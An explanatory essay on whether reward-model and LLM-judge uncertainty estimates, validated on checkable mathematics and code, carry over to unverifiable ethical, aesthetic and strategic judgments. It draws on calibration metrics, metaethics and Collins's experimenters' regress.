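# Does uncertainty validated on checkable tasks carry over to value judgments that cannot be checked?

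## Reward models, uncertainty estimates and the argument for transfer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers train it on human or automated judgments about which outputs are better, then use its scores in place of those judgments, which cost too much to collect for every output. A language model prompted to assess outputs does the same job, and researchers call it a judge. Some reward models and judges also produce an uncertainty estimate, a number meant to show how likely a score or verdict is to be wrong. Confidence is 100% minus the uncertainty, so 10% uncertainty is 90% confidence.

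Anyone can test a confidence estimate where an accepted procedure settles the answer. Unit tests show whether a program works and proof checkers show whether a proof is valid, so after a few thousand cases we can see whether the wrong verdicts were the ones with low confidence. People would also like to rely on these estimates for ethical, aesthetic and strategic judgments, which no accepted procedure can check. Whether good results in mathematics and code give any reason to trust them in ethics or art depends a good deal on how the estimates are produced and what the tests measure.

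### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons. A rater reads a prompt x and two answers and marks the better one, without having to put an absolute grade on either. To get from these marks to scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models with uncertainty estimates, gives it in this form:

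p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1.4 points gives about 80%, and a lead of 3 points gives about 95%. The training penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the answer the rater marked as better and y⁻ is the other answer. The penalty is 0.22 when y⁺ leads by 1.4 points and 1.62 when it trails by 1.4 points. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty. Developers can then use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several answers.

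The probability p is a prediction about raters' choices, not a measure of confidence in that prediction. If a model has learned from ten thousand comparisons of some kind in which the raters split evenly, it should give p = 0.5, and that estimate is not tentative. Statisticians call the variation in raters' choices aleatoric uncertainty, which more data will not remove. They call uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge epistemic, which more data would reduce. *RewardUQ* attributes all the variation to the random choice that the formula describes, and treats any remaining uncertainty about r as epistemic.

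A plain Bradley–Terry model gives no information about that second quantity, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The paper also notes that the training data lose information because a 51% preference and a 99% preference are both recorded as one mark for the winner, which makes the resulting probabilities less reliable.

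### Where the uncertainty comes from

*RewardUQ* gives each answer a score r and an uncertainty u, and draws an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where a larger β gives a wider, more cautious interval. Suppose two answers score 2.0 and 0.6. If each interval extends 0.3 points on either side of the score, the intervals do not overlap, and the probability that the first answer is preferred lies between 69% and 88%. If each extends 0.9 points, they overlap, and the probability could be anything from 40% to 96%. The first answer still has the higher score, but the framework now classes the verdict as unconfident.

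The most common way to obtain u is to train an ensemble of several models separately on the same task, then use the mean of their scores as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Because full copies of a large model take a lot of computing resources, many teams share one base model and train only small additional networks on top of it, or small sets of extra weights inside it. Dropout, which takes even fewer resources, computes the score several times with a single network, switching off random parts each time. All of these methods need a safeguard because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Two ensemble members can agree on every comparison while their scores sit 100 points apart, so a large standard deviation need not mean that they disagree. As a safeguard, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that pulls the scores towards zero.

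An ensemble also cannot reveal a mistake that all its members have learned. The members agree, so the spread is small even though the verdict is wrong, and no penalty corrects this. Such shared errors can equally affect repeated answers from one model or a whole group of human raters.

Bayesian approximation works with a single model. The base language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The method keeps a bell-shaped distribution over weights that fit the training data about as well as the best ones. The uncertainty is then u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H accumulates the differences between the paired answers in the training set. The uncertainty is larger when an answer's embedding lies in directions that the training comparisons covered less often. The estimate therefore depends on how well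 the embedding distinguishes between answers. If the base model gives a strange new poem nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, the strange poem gets a low uncertainty too.

Judges allow simpler methods because one can ask them the same question again. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared the two usual ones. The first, output consistency, runs the model K times on the same question and takes the share of runs that return the majority answer, so eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8. This takes a lot of compute because each run generates a full response, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The second, stated confidence, prompts the model to write a number from 0 to 100 next to its answer. Del and colleagues averaged these numbers over the runs that gave the majority answer, and also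 tried an equal mix of the two signals. On 17 tasks with known answers, the mix with only two runs separated right from wrong answers better than either signal alone did with eight, which suggests that the two signals carry partly different information.

The last method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) instead of its output and predicts whether the answer is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) applies probes to judges and compares them with stated confidence and output consistency. Training a probe requires many examples labeled "right" or "wrong", which are easy to get for mathematics. For poems, one can train a probe on whether readers agreed with the verdict, or use a probe trained on mathematics, but one cannot train it on whether the verdict was correct. Probes therefore raise the question of transfer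 especially directly, because they can learn to predict correctness only from tasks whose answers can be checked.

### Testing an estimate on ten verdicts

Suppose a judge assesses ten proofs, and a proof checker then shows that six verdicts were right and four were wrong. The table gives three uncertainty estimates, A, B and C, for the same ten verdicts.

| Estimate | Confidence on the 6 right verdicts | Confidence on the 4 wrong verdicts | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
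|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all | 60% on all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 95% on all | 85% on all | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| C | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. Estimate A has it perfectly: it puts 60% on ten verdicts, and six of the ten are right. The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right verdicts and the average confidence, and adds up the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of all verdicts:

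ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

Estimate B's verdicts fall into two bins. The six at 95% confidence are all correct, a gap of 0.05, and the four at 85% are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, which is very poor.

Yet B would be far more useful than A to someone deciding which proofs to recheck, because B gives every wrong verdict lower confidence than every right one, while A gives them all the same confidence. The ability to rank right verdicts above wrong ones is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes AUROC without the curve, as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong verdict in which the right one has the higher confidence, with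 ties counting half. There are 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs here. A ties on all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. B ranks all 24 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. C ranks 12 correctly, ties on 10 and gets 2 wrong, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

C is the estimate most people would want, because its confidence levels match its accuracy and also vary with correctness. ECE cannot distinguish C from A, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the measure for this weakness. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It responds to both properties and ranks C first.

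Ten verdicts are too few to show anything about a real system, but the same split between discrimination and calibration appears in large samples. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's stated confidence with a probe on about 3,000 forecasts of news events. The two discriminated about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for stated confidence and 0.758 for the probe. But stated confidence was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.093 compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts to which the model gave about 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those to which it gave 75% came true only 44% of the time.

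An uncertainty estimate that discriminates well but is poorly calibrated can be corrected if the right answers are known. Someone using estimate B can check the ten results and then treat 95% as certainly right and 85% as certainly wrong. Nobody can make that correction for verdicts on poems. A signal that still ranked those verdicts correctly would show which were more likely to be right, but not how likely. Nobody could measure its AUROC either, because that requires comparing verdicts known to be right with verdicts known to be wrong.

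*RewardUQ* compares four methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models: ensembles of small networks on a shared base, ensembles of added weights, dropout and the Bayesian method. The training sets held 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and the base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The paper tests the methods on RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons, and its main ranking rewards confident correct verdicts and penalizes confident wrong ones.

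The Bayesian method performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it after training on one of the three datasets. The choice of base model mattered most. The two methods that leave the base model unchanged did markedly better when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the paper attributes to the larger models' overconfidence.

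A track record for uncertainty estimates applies only to a particular base model with a particular method and training set, so "ensembles give good uncertainty estimates" is not really a finding that could carry over to anything. On RewardBench, a verdict is right when it matches the recorded preference. That preference should coincide with correctness when the choice is between two solutions to an equation, but it may record only what somebody liked when the choice is between two poems.

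### A proof, two poems and a promise

Suppose a judge reads a proposed proof that some equation has no whole-number solutions and returns "valid" with 95% confidence. A proof checker can confirm or refute the verdict, and over a hundred such verdicts, one can count how many were right.

A reward model might also compare two poems about the same winter funeral, one plain and one ornate, and score the plain one higher, again with 95% confidence. Critics can argue over the poems, and a vote would show which one those readers prefer, but it wouldn't establish whether that poem is better.

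A woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. That morning, a stranger in her building needs an interpreter for a hospital appointment and has nobody else to ask. The woman asks an AI system whether to break her promise, and it advises her, with 95% confidence, to go with the stranger. She can check parts of this advice, for instance by ringing the friend to ask who else is coming, but she has nowhere to look up how much a promise should count against a stranger's need.

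### Why people want the estimates to transfer

Much of the work that people hope to hand to AI systems is harder to check than a proof. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments at OpenAI, describes the core problem as sorting outputs into good and bad without access to the true labels, on fuzzy tasks that may lack a single correct answer. Leike's examples include judging which of two replies is less offensive and whether a long series of actions by an AI agent harmed someone. The task Leike cares about most is AI safety research, where it is hard to say what counts as good work. Companies can now pay people to judge outputs, but people will become unreliable judges as the tasks get harder. One of the two broad remedies in the talk is to supervise the system on tasks where supervision works and hope that what it learns generalises to the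 rest. An uncertainty estimate that generalised in the same way would be valuable because it would show where the system's learning had failed to carry over.

The talk also describes an experiment in which Leike's team trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, to see whether the strong models would outperform the weaker ones. They did so to a promising degree on a range of ordinary language tasks, but hardly at all on reward modelling, the task the team cared about. The experiment tested accuracy, not uncertainty, but anyone who had seen only the results on ordinary tasks would have expected too much on reward modelling.

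Meanwhile, the supply of checkable answers has grown greatly. Lean is a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, and in the autumn of 2026 AI systems used it to certify major mathematical results. When OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that some came with Lean certificates and that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it as the least understood of three new results, with the proof's strategy still to be extracted. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved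 the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that by late November nobody had had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had not held up. In December came a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Lean accepted its central theorem, according to a build report described in GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

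Researchers can now check mathematical answers that no person understands. This lets them test a judge's confidence on problems that no human expert could mark, and in principle collect as many labels as they can pay for. Nothing similar exists for judgments about poems or promises. The need for evidence about a judge's confidence is pressing there, so it is natural to want to use the large and growing record from mathematics.

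### The transfer argument

Set out in full, the reasoning from the record to the need has four premises:

1. On checkable tasks, the signal tracks error: verdicts with low uncertainty are wrong less often than verdicts with high uncertainty.
2. A value judgment can be in error in a definite sense.
3. On value judgments, the signal measures what it measured on checkable tasks.
4. The errors that occur in value judgments are of kinds that the signal registers.

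Therefore, low uncertainty on a value judgment is a reason to trust it.

A test like the one with ten verdicts can support only premise 1. An engineer who validates uncertainty estimates on a mathematics benchmark and then trusts them on the poems is also assuming the other three premises, perhaps without noticing.

The argument needs premise 2 because confidence is confidence in being right. If a verdict on the poems can't be right or wrong, then 95% confidence has no error rate to match. The number might still predict which poem readers will like, which could be useful, but it would not be a reason to trust the verdict about the poems themselves.

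Premises 3 and 4 concern the signal, and either can be false while the other is true. A probe trained on proofs may track whether the argument holds together when applied to a proof, but track how conventional the advice sounds when applied to the woman's promise. In that case premise 3 is false. Premise 4 is false if the members of an ensemble all learned from raters who gave too little weight to the needs of strangers. The ensemble's spread still measures disagreement among its members, so premise 3 is true, but the spread is small because the members share the raters' error.

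There is a serious case for accepting both. Advice about a promise, like a proof, can contain a step that does not follow, overlook a consideration, or change when someone rewords the question. If a network has internal signs of weak reasoning, it is not obvious why they should stop working when the subject changes from algebra to ethics. But a mistake about value may involve no weak reasoning, only a consideration that the model consistently gives the wrong weight, with none of those internal signs. The argument depends heavily on how much of the error in value judgments is of this kind.

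The conclusion requires only that discrimination carry over, even weakly, so that verdicts on poems at 95% are right somewhat more often than verdicts at 55%. Calibration need not carry over, so the verdicts at 95% don't have to be right 95 times in 100. Even weak discrimination would mean that advice at 95% gives the woman with the promise somewhat more reason to go to the hospital than the same advice at 55%.

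## What a value judgment can be wrong about

Premise 2 of the transfer argument assumes that judgments about poems and promises can be right or wrong in a definite sense. There are at least five possible senses. Each gives 80% confidence a different meaning, and only some make it possible to test that confidence.

The table applies the candidates to two verdicts: that the woman should break her promise and interpret for the stranger, and that the plain poem is better than the ornate one.

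| Standard of error | The verdict on the promise is right if | The verdict on the poems is right if | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moral or aesthetic fact | she really ought to go to the hospital | the plain poem really is better | No |
| The verdict of most people | most people in some chosen group think she should go | most readers in some chosen group prefer the plain poem | Yes, by taking a vote |
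| The verdict of this user | the woman herself concludes that she should go | this reader prefers the plain poem | Yes, by asking |
| Full reflection | people would think so after weighing every relevant argument | readers would think so after the same process | Only roughly |
| The outcome | going turns out better than keeping the promise would have | the plain poem serves its purpose better than the ornate one would have | In part |

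### Facts, votes and users

Moral realists hold that there are facts about what people ought to do that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and some philosophers believe the same about beauty. On this view, 80% means the same as it does for proofs, namely that eighty of a hundred verdicts at that level match the facts. But nobody can count the matches, because checking a moral verdict against the facts requires another moral judgment. (The philosopher Robert Cummins raises a similar objection to relying on intuitions.) A realist can therefore accept premise 2 and still have no way to test any of the estimates.

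Votes are much easier to collect. If the standard is the verdict of most people, 80% means a majority of some chosen group would agree with the judge in eighty cases out of a hundred. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, note that researchers commonly treat an answer as correct when it matches the human majority. Hardly anyone defends this standard as an account of what makes an act right, since majorities have approved of slavery. The result also depends on who votes: critics might favor the plain poem and the mourners the ornate one.

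The verdict of the individual user is just as easy to score. Here 80% means that this user would agree eighty times in a hundred. This may be the best standard for someone choosing a poem for a father's funeral. Subjectivists, who think that calling something right only reports one's own approval, could defend it for ethics too. But the woman with the promise asked for advice because she hadn't made up her mind, so she had no verdict for the system to match. If she then takes its advice, the system has helped produce the verdict it is scored against, so a more persuasive system would score better. The standard also leaves out the verdicts of her friend and the stranger, who have a good deal at stake.

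### Full reflection

Many philosophers would give more weight to what the woman would conclude if she thought the matter through. The best-known method for thinking such matters through is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls set out in 1971. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

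The woman starts from her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She may judge that people should keep their promises, and also that they should help someone in serious need when doing so requires little sacrifice. She then looks for principles that account for both. "Always keep your promises" fits only the first judgment, so she might try "keep your promises unless the other person would gladly release you" and check what it implies in other cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls favored, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments agree.

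By this standard, 80% confidence means that a person would still hold 80 out of 100 such verdicts after completing the process. Nobody can complete it, because there are always more principles and arguments to consider, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach the ideal. Researchers could run a rough test by giving people a week of arguments and then asking them again, but the new verdicts may be no closer to the ideal than the old ones. The encyclopedia cites an experiment in which the order and wording of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

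There may also be more than one equilibrium. Two careful people can end up with conflicting views, and Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different conclusions if their reflection took a different course. Whether a judgment would survive reflection then has no single answer. One could redefine 80% confidence as the share of people, or of courses of reflection, that reach the verdict, but it would then measure disagreement. Rawls later described a "full" equilibrium, in which everyone's considered judgments affirm the same conception, but this gives a single answer only on matters where everyone would eventually agree.

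Rawls, Norman Daniels and T. M. Scanlon defend reflective equilibrium as a way of justifying moral views, which doesn't imply that its results are true by definition. Scanlon says that someone can apply the method conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the result. David Brink, a moral realist, treats equilibrium as evidence about moral facts, so a verdict could survive all reflection and still be false. Only someone who thinks that moral truth consists in what ideal reflection would endorse can use reflective equilibrium as the final standard of error. David Hume took a similar view of poems in 1757, when he identified the standard of taste with the joint verdict of practiced and unprejudiced critics.

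Rawls also allowed people to begin by discarding judgments in which they have little confidence, much as an engineer might discard a judge's low-confidence verdicts. The encyclopedia describes an objection to this. Suppose someone with far-right commitments also feels a hesitant pull towards equality. Discarding the hesitant judgments would remove the ones that might have corrected the rest.

### How the advice turns out

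Suppose a small publisher asks an AI system whether to bring out a book of poems in spring or autumn, and it recommends autumn with 80% confidence. The natural way to judge this advice is by its result, so the 80% means that in 80 of 100 such cases, following the advice would turn out better than not following it. Businesspeople and generals judge advice this way, and consequentialists, who think the right act is the one with the best results, extend the idea to ethics.

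The publisher can see how many copies sell in autumn, but not how many would have sold in spring. Good sales could also be luck. If several hundred publishers tossed coins to decide whether to follow the system's advice, the difference in average sales between those who followed it and those who didn't would show whether the advice helped. Comparing advice given at 95% confidence with advice given at 55% would then test whether higher confidence goes with greater benefit. Neither comparison would show which individual recommendations were right, and neither is possible for a decision that comes up only once, such as whether to start a war.

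Judging by results also requires a standard for which results are better. A publisher who wants sales can use sales figures. In the promise case, the woman may learn that the appointment went well and that her friend finished at midnight with a sore back, but she would still have to decide whether that was better than the alternative. Mourners can say whether a funeral poem comforted them, but someone has to decide first that the poem's purpose is to comfort.

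### A vote of seventy to thirty

Even with the standard fixed, the same probability can mean different things. Suppose a judge gives each of two poems a 50% chance of being the better one. The judge may lack the information to compare them, perhaps because they are in a dialect that was rare in its training data. It may have learned, correctly, that readers are evenly divided. Or the poems may be equally good, in which case neither is better and 50% is a clumsy way to express a tie. The sensible response differs in each case. Ignorance is a reason to look for more information, disagreement is a reason to ask whose taste matters, and with a tie one can pick either poem.

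The promise raises the same problem. Perhaps going and staying are both permissible for the woman. A system could then be 95% confident that going is permissible but only 10% confident that it is required. Someone who sees only the 10% might take it as a warning against going.

Suppose that 100 raters read the poems and 70 prefer the plain one. The judge picks the plain poem with 70% confidence, and the same thing happens with a hundred other pairs. A rater drawn at random for each pair will agree with the judge about 70 times in 100, so the judge is calibrated to individual raters. But the judge picks the majority's choice every time, so its 70% confidence is 30 points too low when scored against the majority.

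If there is a fact about which poem is better, the split alone doesn't show whether the majority is right. We would also need to know how reliable and independent the raters are. If each independently has a 60% chance of picking the better poem, then starting from even odds, a split of 70 to 30 favors the majority's choice by (0.6/0.4)⁴⁰, or about 11 million to one. (This reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on the reliability of juries.) If each has only a 40% chance, because most people fall for the same superficial effect, the same split favors the minority's choice by the same odds. If the seventy all learned their taste from one teacher, their votes are much weaker evidence than seventy independent opinions. A confidence of 70% that the plain poem is better would be right only by coincidence.

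Baan and colleagues show how badly the usual measures handle such splits. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of 4,645 problems about how one piece of text bears on another, each with 100 human votes. Its creators chose problems on which the original annotators had disagreed. On one part of the collection, Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a small language model, with an imaginary "oracle" whose probabilities for each problem are the exact shares of the human votes.

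The oracle matches the majority 100% of the time and RoBERTa 74%, but the oracle has the worse expected calibration error, 0.25 compared with 0.14. Because the oracle always matches the majority, its error is the gap between 100% and its average confidence, which must have been about 75%. It could get a perfect score only by giving the majority answer 100% confidence, even on questions where its information shows that people are divided.

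The paper proposes comparing a model's probabilities with the whole distribution of human votes. Its strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two, so a model that gives 90% and 10% where people split 70 to 30 is off by 0.2. The oracle's error is zero by this measure. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. After the correction, RoBERTa was badly off on fewer problems, but it also matched people's votes closely on fewer.

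This is an advance for anyone who wants to predict how people's opinions will split, and researchers who score a judge's confidence against human votes have to decide whether to use the majority or the full split. But a model that reproduces the split perfectly has learned what people think, including what they are mistaken about.

### Several good answers

Ties and multiple good answers distort confidence estimates even on questions of fact. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model is asked 20 times for the active ingredient in Tylenol and says "acetaminophen" 18 times, which gives an output consistency of 0.9. Asked 20 times to name any over-the-counter drug for a headache, it again gives 18 correct answers, but six are acetaminophen and twelve are ibuprofen. Acetaminophen now gets a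 confidence of 0.3, although it is a good answer and the model is correct just as often.

The team built MACE, a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, and tested 15 ways of estimating confidence. Many of the questions follow a template, such as naming one person who won a certain award between two dates, so that widening the dates adds correct answers without otherwise changing the question. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one correct answer to 62% on questions with six, while confidence based on output consistency fell from 51% to 36%. A developer who had tested this confidence estimate only on questions with one answer would have found it about 3 points too high on average, but it was 26 points too low on questions with six.

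Nearly all the methods showed some decline, but the size varied a lot. Stated confidence, which was far too high to begin with, fell only from 95% to 92%. When the model was shown several candidate answers before judging whether its own was true, its confidence hardly changed. The problem was worse in larger models, probably because they can produce more of the correct answers and so vary their responses more. Output consistency was 15 points lower on questions with six answers than on questions with one in the 70-billion-parameter model, and 6 points lower in an 8-billion-parameter model.

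Discrimination also fell, though less than the paper's word "collapse" suggests. On single-answer questions, output consistency separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80. When the test mixed all four kinds of question, output consistency scored 0.75, and the paper's own method, which adds up the probabilities the model assigned to all its sampled responses, scored 0.77.

All the questions in MACE are factual, but many value questions probably have several good answers too. There are many good ways to end a poem about a funeral, and a judge or writer that varied among them would look unsure. Adding up the probabilities of different answers helps when the question is what to take for a headache, because ibuprofen and acetaminophen can both be correct. With "keep the promise" and "break the promise", we have to settle the moral question before we know whether to add them up. If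 both are permissible, the varied answers are harmless and adding up their probabilities makes sense. If only one is right, adding them up would count support for the wrong answer as confidence in the right one.

### If moral claims express attitudes

The discussion so far has assumed that moral claims can be true or false. Error theorists and non-cognitivists would object. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains, both hold that there are no moral facts. Error theorists conclude that moral claims are false. If they are right, 80% confidence is 80 points too high, whether the claim is that the woman ought to go or that she ought to keep her promise. Non-cognitivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as approval or desire, rather than state facts, and it is not obvious what 80% confidence in an attitude would mean.

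Michael Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) argues against non-cognitivism from the fact that moral judgments vary in certitude (how sure one is), importance (how much one thinks is at stake) and robustness (how well one's certitude withstands new information). *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (Makins 2021) gives the example of someone who is equally sure that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but thinks torture much worse. If moral judgments are beliefs, this is easy to describe, because the degree of belief is separate from the degree of wrongness. A desire, however, seems to have only strength and stability over time. If its strength represents importance, nothing is left to represent certitude.

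Reward models can also conflate these things. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a large lead in score could come from a choice between an answer that encourages torture and one that doesn't, or between two nearly identical poems, one with a misprint that every rater noticed. The size of the lead therefore doesn't measure how much was at stake. Output consistency is closer to robustness than to certitude, since a judge might change its verdict whenever someone reworded the question and still state 95% confidence each time.

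Non-cognitivists have replied to Smith in several ways. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, suggests that when people wonder whether something is wrong, they wonder what attitude an improved version of themselves would take to it. The woman's certitude that she should keep her promise is her confidence that a cleverer and fully informed version of herself would want her to. The importance of keeping it is how strongly that improved self would want her to. The theory remains non-cognitivist because calling this self "improved" expresses her own desire to follow its wishes.

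MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that this leaves out the most basic moral doubts. The woman could be certain what her cleverer self would want and still wonder whether it was right. Lenman had partly anticipated this objection by allowing that she might admire several kinds of improvement and be unsure whether they would all lead to the same advice, but that is still uncertainty about what imagined versions of her would want.

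Michael Ridge tried to account for the deeper doubt by making certitude also depend on how strongly the woman wants to follow her ideal adviser, relative to her other desires. Bykvist and Olson (2009), in *Expressivism and moral certitude*, replied that on Ridge's account, falling in love would make her less sure of all her moral views, because her other desires would grow stronger. Using the absolute strength of the desire instead doesn't help, because a spell of depression would then have the same effect.

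*Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists* (Sepielli, 2012) separates certitude from importance by using two layers of attitude. On this account, being sure that breaking a promise is a minor wrong means being strongly in favor of mildly blaming people who do it. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that how strongly someone favors the blame can vary for reasons unrelated to certitude. If a demon threatened a woman's family unless she favored blaming promise-breakers, she might come to favor it strongly without being any surer that breaking promises is wrong. Being in favor of something also has no natural maximum, whereas certainty stops at 100%.

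Makins takes a simpler approach and argues that moral doubt is ambivalence. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, which made someone torn between two strong desires look the same as someone who didn't care. Since the 1970s, some have measured the positive and negative sides separately. The woman may strongly want both to help the stranger and to keep her word, and Makins argues that this conflict is her doubt.

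Another approach defines confidence by the odds at which someone would bet, and holds that this works equally well for attitudes and beliefs. It suits quasi-realists, who think that moral claims express attitudes but that people can still properly call them true. *We can believe quasi-realism* (Lillehammer and Moller, 2025) discusses the common worry that a quasi-realist who says everything a realist says has become a realist. A more practical difficulty for testing confidence is that someone would have to declare the winner before the woman could collect on a bet that she ought to go to the hospital.

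*Moral Uncertainty* concludes that non-cognitivists face considerable obstacles but that nobody has shown them to be insurmountable. Even if non-cognitivists can account for degrees of moral doubt, the transfer argument also needs verdicts that can turn out to be wrong. If Makins is right, 80% might describe how far some of the woman's desires outweigh others, but it isn't a prediction that she will be right four times in five. Of these replies, Lenman's comes closest to providing a standard, because there may be a fact about what she would want if she were cleverer and knew everything relevant. That standard is close to full reflection and just as hard to check. Quasi-realists can say that 80% of the verdicts should be true, but they are no more able than realists to count how many are.

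### Ethics, art and strategy

Strategic judgments are the easiest to check. Once people have agreed on a goal, there is usually a fact about whether the advice would serve it, and experiments or repeated use can provide evidence about that fact. Two generals who disagree about a river crossing can both accept the result as evidence. The value judgment lies mainly in choosing the goal and deciding how much risk or damage is acceptable in pursuing it.

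A judgment about a poem is largely about how readers respond to it. Someone who prefers an ornate poem need not think that everyone else is mistaken. There is therefore a much stronger case for using the verdicts of users and readers as the standard, and both are easy to collect. A bookshop recommending poems may need only confidence that predicts who will like which poem. A critic who calls a popular poem bad needs more, because that claim makes no sense if popularity is the standard.

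Ethics is the hardest case. When people disagree about whether the woman should break her promise, they usually think that someone is mistaken and that a vote wouldn't settle it. The standards that fit this way of thinking are moral facts and full reflection, but no one can score a hundred verdicts against either. An engineer can satisfy premise 2 by using votes as the standard instead, and then measure calibration as precisely as the budget allows. But the argument would then support trusting the system's 80% only as a forecast of what most people would say.

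## Trusting an instrument beyond the cases on which it was checked

Suppose there is a fact, which nobody can check, about whether the woman should break her promise. The transfer argument still has to justify trusting a judge's confidence about promises because of its track record on proofs. Scientists take a similar step when they check an instrument on something familiar and then use it to measure something nobody has measured before. Philosophers and sociologists have long argued about when this is reasonable, and much of their debate is about one such instrument, an aluminum bar in Maryland.

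### Weber's detector

According to general relativity, accelerating masses give off gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them by hanging a large aluminum bar in a vacuum and fitting it with crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. Other disturbances make a bar vibrate too, so he looked for moments when two bars in different places vibrated strongly at the same time. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* puts Weber's 1969 count at about seven peaks a day.

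That was roughly a thousand times the rate that calculations from Einstein's theory allowed, as Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, notes. Six other groups looked for the waves and found nothing. By 1975 nearly all physicists thought that Weber was wrong. (The waves do exist, but physicists first detected them in 2015, with a far more sensitive instrument.)

If a detector finds no gravitational waves, there may be none, or the detector may not work. To rule out a faulty detector, several critics of Weber calibrated their bars by sending in artificial pulses of known energy, and the bars registered them. Weber's way of analyzing the signal failed to pick up such pulses.

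The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, argues that this test could not settle it. His reasoning starts from a circle:

1. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
2. Whether the correct result is several peaks a day or none depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth.
3. To find that out, physicists have to build a good detector and look.

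Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. Calibrating with an artificial pulse, which the experimenters know is there, offers a way out only if the pulse affects the bar in nearly the same way as a gravitational wave would. This assumption is usually too obvious for anyone to notice, but one researcher questioned it because an electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. The researcher tried to calibrate with gravity itself by spinning a small bar near the detector. Collins (1985) points out in *Changing Order* that Weber could have rejected even this test, because the pull of a nearby spinning object is not a wave. Instead, Weber accepted the electrostatic test and lost one way to defend his results. On Collins's account, calibration helped end the dispute because physicists agreed to limit the interpretations they would consider.

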